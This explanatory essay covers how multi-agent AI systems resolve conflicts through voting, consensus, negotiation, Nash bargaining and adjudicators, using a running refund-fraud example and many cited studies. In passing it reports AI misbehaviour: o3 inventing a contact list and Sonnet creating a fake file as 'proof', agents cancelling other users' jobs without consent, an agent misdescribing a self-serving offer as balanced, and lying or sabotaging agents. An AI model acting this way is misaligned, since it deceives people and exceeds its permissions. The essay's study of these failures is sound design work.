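Voting also lets uninformed agents outvote an informed one. Anthropic's tests with hidden information showed that discussion often doesn't fix this, even though the informed agent can tell the others what it knows. Anthropic compares the failure with human groups, whose discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows. Members either never mention the facts that only they hold or stop pressing them once the others seem to agree.

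Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter would leave them open to false reports. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. But an agent that always sides with the group would do badly when a dissenter has information the others lack. It's easier to collect every agent's facts in a shared record before anyone votes, so that the group depends less on who speaks up.

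Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether a team makes good use of an expert. In one task, four agents ranked 15 items by their value to survivors of a yacht fire. Only one agent, the team's expert, had human experts' reasoning about each item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 56% more error than the expert's own. Telling the team who the expert was did not help; its ranking then had 59% more error than the expert's.

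The main cause seems to have been compromise. In a similar task about a crash on the Moon, the expert explained why the team should not move a heating unit up the list. Another agent proposed moving it up a little anyway, as a middle position. In two of the three tasks, teams whose members compromised more often performed significantly worse. Teams also fell further behind their expert as they grew from two agents to eight. At the refund desk, a similar compromise might be to send half of the $240 to someone who is probably a thief.

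Those tasks used small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included newer models on five academic benchmarks. These teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% when they did not know who the expert was, and by 3.7% to 24.2% when they were told. The paper's headline finding gives the first range for teams that knew who the expert was, which its detailed results don't quite support.

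The researchers also compared the teams with a very demanding standard, an imaginary team that picks the right member on every question. When they told the real teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but a real system would rarely have that help. Without it, teams scored below the best single model on all five, though on four of them the gap was two points or less, which means little with only 100 questions per benchmark. So a team of good models may waste less expertise than the paper's title suggests, but there is little sign that an ordinary discussion beats asking the best model.

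The habit of compromise does make teams harder to sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, the teams did hardly any worse. The researchers suspect that discussion dilutes bad advice just as it dilutes good advice, though nobody on these teams had expert knowledge that could be diluted. A group decision therefore offers some protection if a designer fears that an attacker may take over one agent, but the system should follow a single agent if that agent reliably knows more than the others.

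### Voting compared with consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared three consensus rules with different thresholds and four voting rules, keeping everything else the same. Three agents, mostly running a small Llama 3 model, discussed each problem. Voting scored an average of 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on three reasoning tests, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on three knowledge tests.

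This led to the advice to vote on reasoning problems and seek consensus on factual ones, but the evidence was uneven. Voting beat consensus by 26.4 points on murder-mystery puzzles and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but by only 0.2 on the third reasoning test. The results were also noisy. With three agents, a majority and a supermajority of "more than 66%" should both require two agents to agree, yet scores under those two rules differed by up to 3.5 points. Approval voting, which lets agents vote for as many answers as they like, produced no winner in 59% of votes because the agents approved answers so readily.

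A newer study, *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), points to the strength of the model instead. It gave groups of three agents 264 yes-or-no questions about whether articles of Japanese law support a given statement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three yearly sets of questions.

| Model | One agent, simple prompt | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
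| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models, which have at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but worse with the two that have 8 billion. Nguyen and colleagues explain that stronger models find and correct one another's errors in discussion, while weaker ones give in too early. The type of question was the same throughout, so the advice to choose a rule by the type of task is incomplete.

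The single-agent column matters more to a designer. The strongest model did no better in a group than alone, and the weakest did clearly worse. A voting group of small Qwen agents matched one large Qwen agent, so voting might save money where small models are cheap. But four models are too few to establish a rule, and some of the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. Neither study included any of today's leading models.

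In both studies, adding agents tended to raise accuracy slightly, while adding rounds of discussion tended to lower it. Pappu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li, which found that when agents debate and then vote, nearly all of the improvement comes from the vote. So a designer with computation to spare should usually use it to generate more separate answers and keep the discussion short.

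### Majorities that contradict themselves

Even competent, independent voters can produce a contradictory result. Suppose the retailer pays a refund only if the writer owns the account and the machine arrived broken. In this version of the case, the advisory agent believes the writer owns the account but thinks the photograph is fake.

| | Does the writer own the account? | Did the machine arrive broken? | Should the retailer pay? |
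|---|---|---|---|
| Task agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety agent | No | Yes | No |
| Advisory agent | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each agent's are consistent. The retailer pays if the orchestrator has the agents vote on the two facts but not if it has them vote on the refund itself, so the outcome depends on how someone wrote the ballot.

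A better way of counting votes won't remove the problem. List and Pettit (2002) proved that no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers while meeting three modest conditions. The procedure must accept any consistent set of opinions, give every voter equal weight, and decide each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

The designer therefore has to give something up, and it is better to decide what before a dispute arises. Voting only on the facts and deriving the decision from them lets an auditor see the reason for each payment and lets the retailer assign each fact to the agent best able to check it. But a yes-or-no vote does not record how uncertain each fact is. If there is an 80% chance that the writer owns the account and an independent 80% chance that the machine arrived broken, the chance that both are true is only 64%.

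That is far too low for this retailer. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of votes would reveal the doubt. It would also avoid the contradiction, because the agents would never vote on the refund itself. This method works only if the probabilities are roughly right, which the retailer has to check against past cases.

### When to vote

Voting works best when the question is factual, the agents are about equally good at answering it, all of them have seen the evidence, and the two possible mistakes would do about equal harm. For example, agents could vote on whether a photograph shows a cracked tank or a dirty one, but voting is a poor way to decide whether to pay someone who may be a thief. Discussion is more useful when the agents have different facts, as long as they share those facts with each other.

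If the system uses a vote, each agent should write down its answer before seeing the others'. Kaesberg and colleagues found that having agents draft solutions independently first raised scores by up to 3.3%. Another method, which also limited what the agents could tell each other later, raised them by up to 7.4%. Reid and colleagues recommend blind first answers too, and suggest varying the speaking order so that the same agent doesn't always influence the others by going first. They suggest adding an agent whose job is to disagree, and keeping the discussion history short because false agreement tends to build up over many rounds.

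Blind answers prevent agents from copying each other, but not from making the same mistake separately. Using different models and prompts can reduce those shared errors, though the gain may be small. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real.

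A mixture of models could not have helped much there because all the agents relied on the same false file, but different evidence would have helped more. For the coffee machine, one agent could examine the photograph, another could ask the courier whether it recorded any damage, and a third could check whether other customers have reported cracked tanks from the same batch. Even if these agents all ran on the same model, they could be more independent than three different models given the same photograph.

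## Negotiating over a shared resource

When agents want different amounts of the same resource, they can often negotiate a division that gives each of them part of it, whereas a veto or a vote leaves one side with nothing.

### What agents can split

Budgets, staff time and a generator's output can be divided, so an amount between two proposals is usually workable. The last $300 in the retailer's goodwill fund can't cover both the $240 claim for the coffee machine and the $150 claim for the blender. The retailer could instead pay the customers $200 and $100, pay them $150 each, or pay one today and the other tomorrow.

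The gate either permits or refuses a refund to a suspicious new card, since paying half would still reward a thief. The agents might instead compromise across cases, with the task agent overruling the safety agent on every second refund it flags. In the refund case, this would release 9 of the 18 harmful proposals the safety agent catches, and the system would miss a total of 11 a day. The daily loss would be 1,149 units, compared with 298 under the safety veto.

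Two agents can meet in the middle only if the options between their proposals are also acceptable. They could agree on any goodwill payment between $100 and $200, but there is no option between the old card and the new one. The three agents that Anthropic told to rewrite one backend in different languages had the same problem. Agents without a middle option can only look for a new one, such as the gift card, or leave the choice to someone else.

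### Generators and batteries

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* compares three ways of negotiating on a simulated power network with two diesel generators, three solar units and two batteries. A cost agent aims to keep power cheap, and a resilience agent aims to save diesel and keep the batteries charged. Both run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They clash in the 19th hour of the day, when the cost agent would run the generators at their full 0.6 megawatts and draw 0.3375 megawatts from the batteries. The resilience agent would keep the generators off and charge the batteries at 0.3375 megawatts.

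In direct negotiation, the agents send each other offers and counteroffers. In mediation, they send their offers to a third agent, which suggests a compromise. In the fixed procedure, an ordinary program replaces the mediator and calculates each suggestion. None of the three methods requires either agent to reveal its private objectives.

The program suggests a weighted average of the agents' proposals, called a weighted centroid:

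cₖ = Σ wᵢₖxᵢₖ ÷ Σ wᵢₖ

Here xᵢₖ is the list of device settings that agent i proposes in round k, and wᵢₖ is the agent's weight. Every weight starts at 1. In later rounds it is

wᵢₖ = |xᵢ₀ − cₖ₋₁| ÷ |xᵢₖ − cₖ₋₁|

which is the distance from the agent's opening proposal to the last centroid, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that centroid. An agent that has halved the distance therefore gets a weight of 2.

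Here is one round with invented numbers, for one generator and one battery. Positive battery numbers mean the battery is supplying power, and negative ones mean it is charging. The opening proposals are (6, 4) and (0, −4), so the first centroid is their midpoint, (3, 0). Each proposal is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from it. The cost agent then makes a concession, and the resilience agent refuses to move.

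| | Opening proposal | Next proposal | Distance from (3, 0) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost agent | (6, 4) | (3, 2.5) | 2.5 | 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2 |
| Resilience agent | (0, −4) | (0, −4) | 5 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |

The new generator setting is (2 × 3 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3 = 2, and the new battery setting is (2 × 2.5 − 1 × 4) ÷ 3 = 0.33. With equal weights, the battery would have charged at 0.75, and the resilience agent would have gained by being stubborn.

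An agent doesn't gain from every concession, though. If the cost agent had moved halfway to the centroid on both devices, to (4.5, 2), its weight would also have been 2, but the centroid would have stayed at (3, 0) because the extra weight would only have offset the concession. The agent does better to concede mainly on the device it cares about less, because the centroid then moves toward its preferred setting on the other. If two agents dispute a single setting, they have nothing to trade, and the centroid stays at the midpoint unless one of them moves past it.

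A stubborn agent can still prevent an agreement. The researchers illustrated each method with one randomly chosen trial. Direct negotiation took 5 rounds and ended with the generators off and the batteries supplying 0.099 and 0.136 megawatts. Mediation took 9 rounds, and the fixed procedure reached no agreement within its 10-round limit because the resilience agent would not let the batteries switch from charging to supplying power. That agent had cut its flexibility, the number that sets how far it will move, from 0.3 in the early rounds to 0.02 by the last. The program then applied its final centroid anyway, so the agent's refusal only delayed the decision.

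One trial of each method can't show how often it fails, so the researchers ran 20 trials and scored each agent's result from 0 (its worst possible outcome) to 1 (its best).

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Both agents did better than the midpoint under every method, though the mediator barely helped the cost agent. Direct negotiation came closest to deals in which neither agent could have done better without hurting the other. But its results varied most between trials, and individual deals were often lopsided. The averages don't show this lopsidedness, probably because deals that favored different agents cancel out. Mediation and the fixed procedure were steadier and fairer. The study covers one hour on one network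 with one model, so it is weak evidence for choosing a method elsewhere.

### What to tell the other side

A mediator can also receive information that the negotiators should not give each other. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents traded two resources, each for its own gain. In one comparison across 30 markets, four models negotiating directly achieved larger total gains when each agent knew only which resource the other preferred than when it knew the other's exact values. An agent that knows exactly how much the other side would gain can tell how much it can demand.

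The reverse was true when a mediator proposed a trade for both agents to accept or reject. With exact values, the mediator came close to the largest possible total gain. With less information, it did worse than direct negotiation, in which the agents could learn from each other's offers. The mediator was also instructed to maximize the total gain, so its success did not depend only on who had the information.

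The effect of exact values on direct talks depends on the model. In the main experiment, they lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. If a retailer hasn't tested its own model, it should probably let the two agents claiming from the goodwill fund tell a mediator, rather than each other, the least their customers would accept.

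Agents also misdescribe their offers. GPT-5.1 called one counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and the two agreed on a more even deal.

### An agent for every user

Negotiation can't help if the agents never start it. Paliskara and colleagues compared two arrangements, one in which each user had a separate agent and one in which a single coordinator acted for everyone. Their 77 scenarios covered four shared resources: an overnight token budget for AI jobs, a queue for merging code before a release, a full clinic calendar, and a group order or booking.

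In one scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. Nadia needed 72 million for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wanted 54 million for a paper, but his later runs mattered less than the early ones. Omar wanted 72 million for routine checks, and Rosa's 90 million could wait until Friday. A sensible division is easy to find, since all of Nadia's jobs and the first five of Viktor's ten total 99 million. But each researcher's agent started with only that researcher's request, so it had to ask the other agents what their users' requests were for.

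The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other. The first figure in each pair is for Opus 5 and the second for Sonnet 5.

| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| Release queue | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
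| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time, and displaced patients rebooked | 70.2% / 44.8% | 84.6% / 59.6% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. In the clinic, where agents also shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded less often with messages (69.5%) than without them (81.0%).

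Many agents in large teams did nothing about the token budget. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted on it fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The software let any agent cancel any job, and some agents interfered too much. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 never did.

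Episodes with this kind of interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. A designer who measured only the total value of finished work would therefore encourage agents to cancel other people's jobs. The counts are approximate because a language model judged whether the other agent had consented, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's.

### Leads, priorities and unread messages

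Paliskara and colleagues then gave the token-budget teams a lead that had no jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could change a job, though the other agents could watch and make requests. In the other, the lead only advised, and the agents kept their tools but were told by their users to follow the lead's decisions. Only the advisory lead's plan depends on the other agents' cooperation.

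Teams with either kind of lead beat teams without one at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator too. That comparison favors the leads, because the researchers told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. All the teams with leads ran on Claude models, which rarely interfered with other users' jobs. Exclusive tools are safer for agents that do interfere.

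Adding a lead agent without clear priorities can make matters worse. In the hardest release scenario, it lowered the value of merged code from 65% to 38% of the best possible for Opus 5, and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Telling the agents the release manager's order of priority, without adding a lead, raised Opus 5 to 97% but Sonnet 5 only to 67%. When the researchers also told the agents to drop the last item on the list, Sonnet 5 reached 95% and Opus 5 reached 83%. The tests of stated priorities used about five episodes per scenario, so their exact figures are unreliable. Still, knowing what the release manager wants seems to matter more than having one agent in charge.

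Group orders went wrong for another reason. The agent that confirmed the order had been sent the request in question in 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, but had it in view when confirming in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed orders and let only a lead check out, Opus 5 teams honored the request in 47.4% of reruns, barely more than the 45.5% with no change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the rate from 45.5% to 73.1% for Opus 5 and from 30.3% to 62.3% for Sonnet 5.

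### Conflicts decided by arrival order

Software often settles a resource conflict without anyone choosing a winner. The goodwill fund holds $300, so it can't pay both the $240 coffee machine claim and the $150 blender claim. It pays whichever arrives first, even if only by half a second, and rejects the other for lack of money. The log shows a payment and a shortage of money, so nobody reading it would know there had been a dispute.

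In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how processing order affects the outcome when simple scripted agents move on a grid. They processed the same six moves in all 720 possible orders. Handling the moves one at a time produced up to six different final arrangements, while handling them together, with priorities fixed beforehand, always produced just one. An older version of their software, which checked every request against the same starting state, overbooked the resource in all 72 cases where demand exceeded capacity, just as two refund agents could both spend the same $300.

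The system could reject every conflicting request, which removes the effect of arrival order but can bring work to a halt. When six agents had to get through a doorway, 31.25% reached their goals under this rule, compared with 90.28% when random tickets decided who went first. Granting requests in order of arrival was almost as efficient, at 89.58%. A fixed ranking by ID number got 91.67% of agents to their goals, but it can favor the same agent every time, which is unfair to customers.

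Serving requests in order of arrival also rewards agents for rushing. Anthropic gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, and the agents wrote programs that polled it 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Who speaks first can strongly affect how a negotiation divides the gains. In Erdogan and colleagues' price bargaining, each side knew the other's exact limits. When only one offer and one reply were allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it. Allowing six messages brought those shares closer together, to 74.5% and 32.6%, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% or 17.4% depending on who started.

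A fixed tie-break also ignores what the loser has to give up. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of two robots that both choose goal G, when one of them must go to goal H instead. Robot 1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If the tie-break gives G to the lower-numbered robot, robot 2 has to go to H and the team finishes in 8 steps. If robot 2 gets G, the team finishes in 5.

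The researchers replaced the tie-break with copies of a language model, one for each robot, which separately chose the robot that should win. With five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. With all seven, the robots finished sooner on average than with the tie-break, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. The similarity between copies of a model makes them poor voters, but it probably helped here because they had to make the same choice. The robots also shared one goal, unlike agents with clashing mandates. A retailer could apply the idea by having the fund compare what each customer would lose by waiting.

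### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the best-known rule for choosing among possible deals. It measures how much each party gains compared with having no deal, and picks the deal for which the product of the gains is largest:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u is what the deal is worth to a party and d is what that party gets without a deal. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Under the deal with the highest product, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept his ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56, so the rule selects the more even deal.

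Nash proved that his bargaining rule is the only one that meets four conditions. No other deal may be better for one party without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions must get equal results. The deal must not change if one party measures value in different units, and it must not change if options the parties did not choose are removed. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains these conditions in detail.

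The rule needs a fallback because it measures gains from that point. Suppose both agents claiming from the goodwill fund value each dollar equally, and neither gets anything without a deal. The product of their gains is largest when each gets $150. Now suppose that without a deal the coffee machine customer would receive $100 and the blender customer nothing. The best division becomes $200 and $100, which puts each $100 ahead of the fallback. The retailer should set the fallback itself, since an agent that could change it would control the outcome.

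Comparable stakes matter because the rule needs no common scale for the two parties and so ignores how much each has at stake. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff, and doubling the value of every outcome to the EU leaves the tariff unchanged. The rule is therefore unsuitable for the refund desk, where a missed harm is fifty times as bad as a false block. It suits two customers with similar claims on one fund much better.

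The rule also favors the party that is less averse to risk. In Kıbrıs's example, making the candidate country more risk-averse lowers the tariff it can charge from 1/2 to 1/3. A safety agent is cautious by design, so it could be disadvantaged in the same way.

Nash assumed that bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences, but language models often differ in skill. Erdogan and colleagues scored price deals with a version of Nash's product in which an even split earns 1 and no deal earns 0. When Grok 4.7 agents learned each other's exact limits, their agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but the average score of their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, which is what a split of about 96 to 4 would earn. A high agreement rate may therefore mean only that one side keeps giving in.

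### Limits that agents cannot bargain away

Suppose the safety agent wants to block any refund with more than a 2% chance of harm, and the task agent wants to block nothing, a limit of 100%. If they split the difference, the limit becomes 51%. In the refund case, only the proposals that both the safety and advisory agents flag exceed that limit, so the result would be the same as under majority rule, a loss of about 930 units a day instead of 298. A more extreme opening demand would move the limit further in the task agent's favor, but 100% is already the highest possible.

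If a thief has taken over the coffee machine customer's account, the real owner is the person most at risk but has no agent in the negotiation to refuse a compromise. Safety limits should therefore determine which deals are possible before bargaining starts. This is less drastic than strict priority, because the agents can still weigh cost and convenience among the remaining options.

In the power-grid study, the tool that helps each agent choose its next offer searches only the settings that the network and its devices allow, so the agents cannot agree to run a 0.3-megawatt generator at 0.4 megawatts. The average of two allowed proposals is also allowed. Likewise, the gate at the refund desk could block payments to a new card on any account whose owner has not been confirmed, whatever the agents agree, and leave them to negotiate over the goodwill fund.

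But safety is sometimes a matter of degree. The resilience agent protects the network against future shortages. More stored power always makes the network a little safer, and no particular level of charge separates a safe network from an unsafe one. If the agent's preferences were a fixed limit, the generators would stay off and the batteries would keep charging until they were full, however expensive power became, so it makes sense for this agent to bargain.

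The refund desk faces a similar question when deciding how long to hold a suspicious refund. A longer hold gives the real owner more time to notice a hijacked account but keeps honest customers waiting. The retailer could set a minimum hold of one hour after any change of email address and let the agents negotiate a longer one, up to two days. A customer with a broken coffee machine might then get the money the same afternoon, but a thief could not persuade the agents to pay immediately.

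## Referring the dispute to an adjudicator

Some disputes have no compromise to negotiate, and a veto or a vote would settle them without anyone weighing the reasons. The system can instead send them to an adjudicator, which some software guides call an arbiter.

The main argument for an adjudicator is that it has neither agent's mandate, so it can weigh the risk of fraud against the harm to honest customers. It is also needed only when the agents disagree. If it reviews only the safety agent's objections, it handles 67 cases a day at the refund desk.

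*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a case in which weighing the specialists' reasons worked better than counting their votes. Three models acted as medical specialists, and two of them rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no signs of inflammation elsewhere in the body and scans showed no abscess. A model acting as the attending physician sided with the third specialist because the physical signs pointed to mastitis and the missing signs would appear only in advanced cases. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the design.

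*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports results on math problems where most agents were wrong but a minority was right. On grade-school problems, an ordinary model judge picked the right answer in only 6.7% of these cases, while a method that compared the evidence on each branch of the agents' reasoning did so in 65.4%. The gap was much smaller on competition problems, where the judge scored 72.7% and the comparison method 81.8%. So an adjudicator may not side with a correct minority unless its procedure requires it to examine the evidence.

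### What a ruling is worth

The best rule based only on the agents' flags is the safety veto, so an adjudicator with no other information can at best match its loss of 298 units a day, and it can easily do worse. Suppose it rules correctly in 90% of the 67 cases. It frees 44 honest customers, which cuts the daily loss by 88 units, but it also releases 1.8 harmful proposals, which adds 180, so the loss rises to 390. Even an adjudicator that freed every honest customer would have to block about 95% of the harmful proposals to match the veto.

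Suppose the adjudicator gathers new evidence by sending a code to the phone number on file in all 67 cases, and that 95% of real owners and 5% of thieves enter it correctly. When only the safety agent objects, a correct code lowers the chance of harm from 14% to 0.9%, well below the 2% break-even point, so the adjudicator releases the payment. When both agents object, the chance of harm is still about 10% after a correct code, so the payment stays blocked.

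The desk then misses 2.4 harmful proposals a day and blocks 7.1 harmless ones, for a loss of 250 units. This assumes that every dispute is about who owns the account and that the code's errors are unrelated to the agents'. Still, most of the benefit comes from the code rather than the adjudicator's judgment.

### The AWS arbiter pattern

*AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, practical guidance from AWS for its cloud-computing customers, describes an arbiter that runs only when a specialized agent requests it. The request is an event, a message that starts the arbiter, and the arbiter returns its decision as another event. Because routine work never passes through the arbiter, the arbiter doesn't become a bottleneck.

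AWS keeps the arbiter's three types of policy in a separate store, outside all the agents. A company can then correct a bad policy without reinstalling the arbiter, and the agents can't each apply their own version.

| Conflict | Policy | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compete for a resource | Priority order | Which customer the goodwill fund pays first |
| Agents reach conflicting decisions | Confidence scores | Whether to pay for the coffee machine |
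| An action breaks a limit | Instructions for undoing it | Cancelling store credit above the limit |

If the arbiter cannot resolve a conflict, the system automatically passes it to a person. AWS also recommends recording which pairs of agents clash most often, since redesigning how those pairs work together should help most.

AWS offers this as design guidance and reports no results from it. Parts of it also suit a refund desk poorly. An instruction to undo a payment is of little use once a thief has the money. The arbiter also acts only when an agent requests it, but Xie and colleagues found that agents often notice a conflict and carry on regardless. The policy gate should therefore file the dispute itself whenever the safety agent objects.

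### From filing to appeal

The filing can be the record the system made when it detected the conflict. The payment stays on hold, and each agent gets one chance to reply before a deadline.

The evidence should come from records that neither side can edit. Ruan proposes that appellate agents rely on audit trails signed by the hardware that produced them. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) penalizes agents that fail to provide valid signed records by denying them access to later joint tasks. The adjudicator must also be able to run checks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses that term only for a judge that obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reassesses an earlier judgment, not for a model that passively scores what it receives. At the refund desk, the adjudicator should at least be able to request the code.

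The adjudicator doesn't need a count of the agents supporting each side. In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (2026), it receives excerpts of the evidence and a record of the agents questioning one another, but no vote counts to use as weights.

The standard then sets how sure the adjudicator has to be and which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. At the refund desk, it would include the 2% limit on the chance of harm. An instruction to "balance safety and service" would leave the adjudicator to invent its own threshold.

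The standard should also let the adjudicator leave a question open, though a model may not use that option. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had four models check claims against evidence and allowed them to answer "conflicting" or "insufficient" instead of picking a side. On 150 claims labeled conflicting in the dataset, the models picked a side 21% to 48% of the time, even with detailed instructions and three worked examples of when not to. With a neutral prompt, they did so 59% to 64% of the time. When asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. Nobody has independently validated the labels, so picking a side may have been reasonable in some cases.

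Xu suggests having one component produce the verdict and another decide whether it takes effect. At the refund desk, the second component could reject any ruling to pay that leaves one of the safety agent's objections unanswered.

The adjudicator should send every agent on the case a written decision that gives a finding on each objection, the evidence for that finding and the rule applied. The gate enforces the decision, so it binds the agents whether or not they accept it. If the task agent loses, it can't file the same refund again under a new number or pay the customer in store credit instead.

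An appeal should require either new evidence, as a veto should, or a specific error, such as a rule the adjudicator overlooked. A different person or system should hear it, because the same model given the same file will probably make the same mistake.

### Past decisions as evidence

An adjudicator could also look at how the retailer decided similar cases. Ruan hopes that rulings will accumulate into a body of "Machine Case Law". In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how past cases affect models that decide refund and warranty requests under written policies. In one close call, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs. The researchers then showed the model three similar but weaker requests. The model never approved the guest's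 refund when the outcome recorded for those requests was "deny", and approved it all six times when the outcome was "approve".

Across 65 close calls, changing the recorded outcomes of past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only to 29 points, and warning it that the records might be wrong reduced it to 22.

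Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the recorded outcomes of past cases, but the facts of those cases still affected their decisions. With the outcomes removed, all six Claude and GPT models were less likely to approve a request next to strong past cases than next to weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. For example, a guest's complaint about getting only ten minutes of hot water seems minor next to a complaint from a guest who had none. Yao and colleagues chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, so decisions in clear-cut cases may be less sensitive to past cases. Even so, the retailer would do better to use past rulings to improve the written standard than to bring them into individual hearings.

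### A formula in place of a judge

The adjudicator can be an ordinary program that scores each side's evidence by a fixed formula. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built such a scorer for agents that write contradictory facts to a shared memory. By default, a claim's score is

Ψ = (R + C + T) ÷ 3

R measures how recent the claim is and halves every 24 hours. C rates the evidence, with 0.90 for a fully relevant database record and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported claim. T is the share of the agent's past claims in that field that proved correct, and starts at 0.5. The formula ignores how confident an agent says it is, because an agent could otherwise win by exaggerating. AWS's guidance doesn't specify where its confidence scores should come from, so a designer following it should also ignore agents' stated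 confidence. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the program keeps both claims and leaves the conflict open.

Suppose the memory holds a three-day-old database record showing that the coffee machine customer's email address changed. The task agent now writes, without evidence, that the account has had no recent changes. The record scores (0.125 + 0.90 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.51, and the task agent's claim scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.60, so the unsupported claim wins. If R halved every 30 days instead, the record would score 0.78 and win easily. When a formula gives a badly wrong result like this, anyone can see which setting to change.

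The researchers compared the scorer with a rule that keeps the latest claim. Precision is the share of decided conflicts that the method got right, and coverage is the share of all conflicts that it decided.

| Test | Precision: scorer / latest claim | Coverage: scorer / latest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rumors on Twitter | 17.7% / 16.0% | 73.7% / 100% |
| Questions answered from web sources | 42.2% / 38.4% | 20.6% / 89.5% |
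| Synthetic agent memory | 69.2% / 58.8% | 57.7% / 96.6% |

Only the gain in precision on synthetic memory is unlikely to be due to chance. The stronger result is that the method less often chose a wrong claim when the correct one was available. Such errors fell from 12.2% to 3.9% of decided conflicts on the web questions and from 23.3% to 12.7% on synthetic memory. The drawback is that nearly four-fifths of the web questions stayed undecided. On the rumors, the program used a simple word list to judge what each tweet claimed, which gave evidence too poor for any formula to do much with.

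Jlassi and colleagues didn't test a language model as the judge, so their study can't show whether one would be better than a scorer. A scorer suits disputes over logged facts, such as when an email address changed. It can't use a photograph or a customer's explanation until something else converts them into numbers. The same input consistently produced the same final record only when claims arrived one at a time. When they arrived together, the result was reproducible in 30% of runs on one workload and never on two others.

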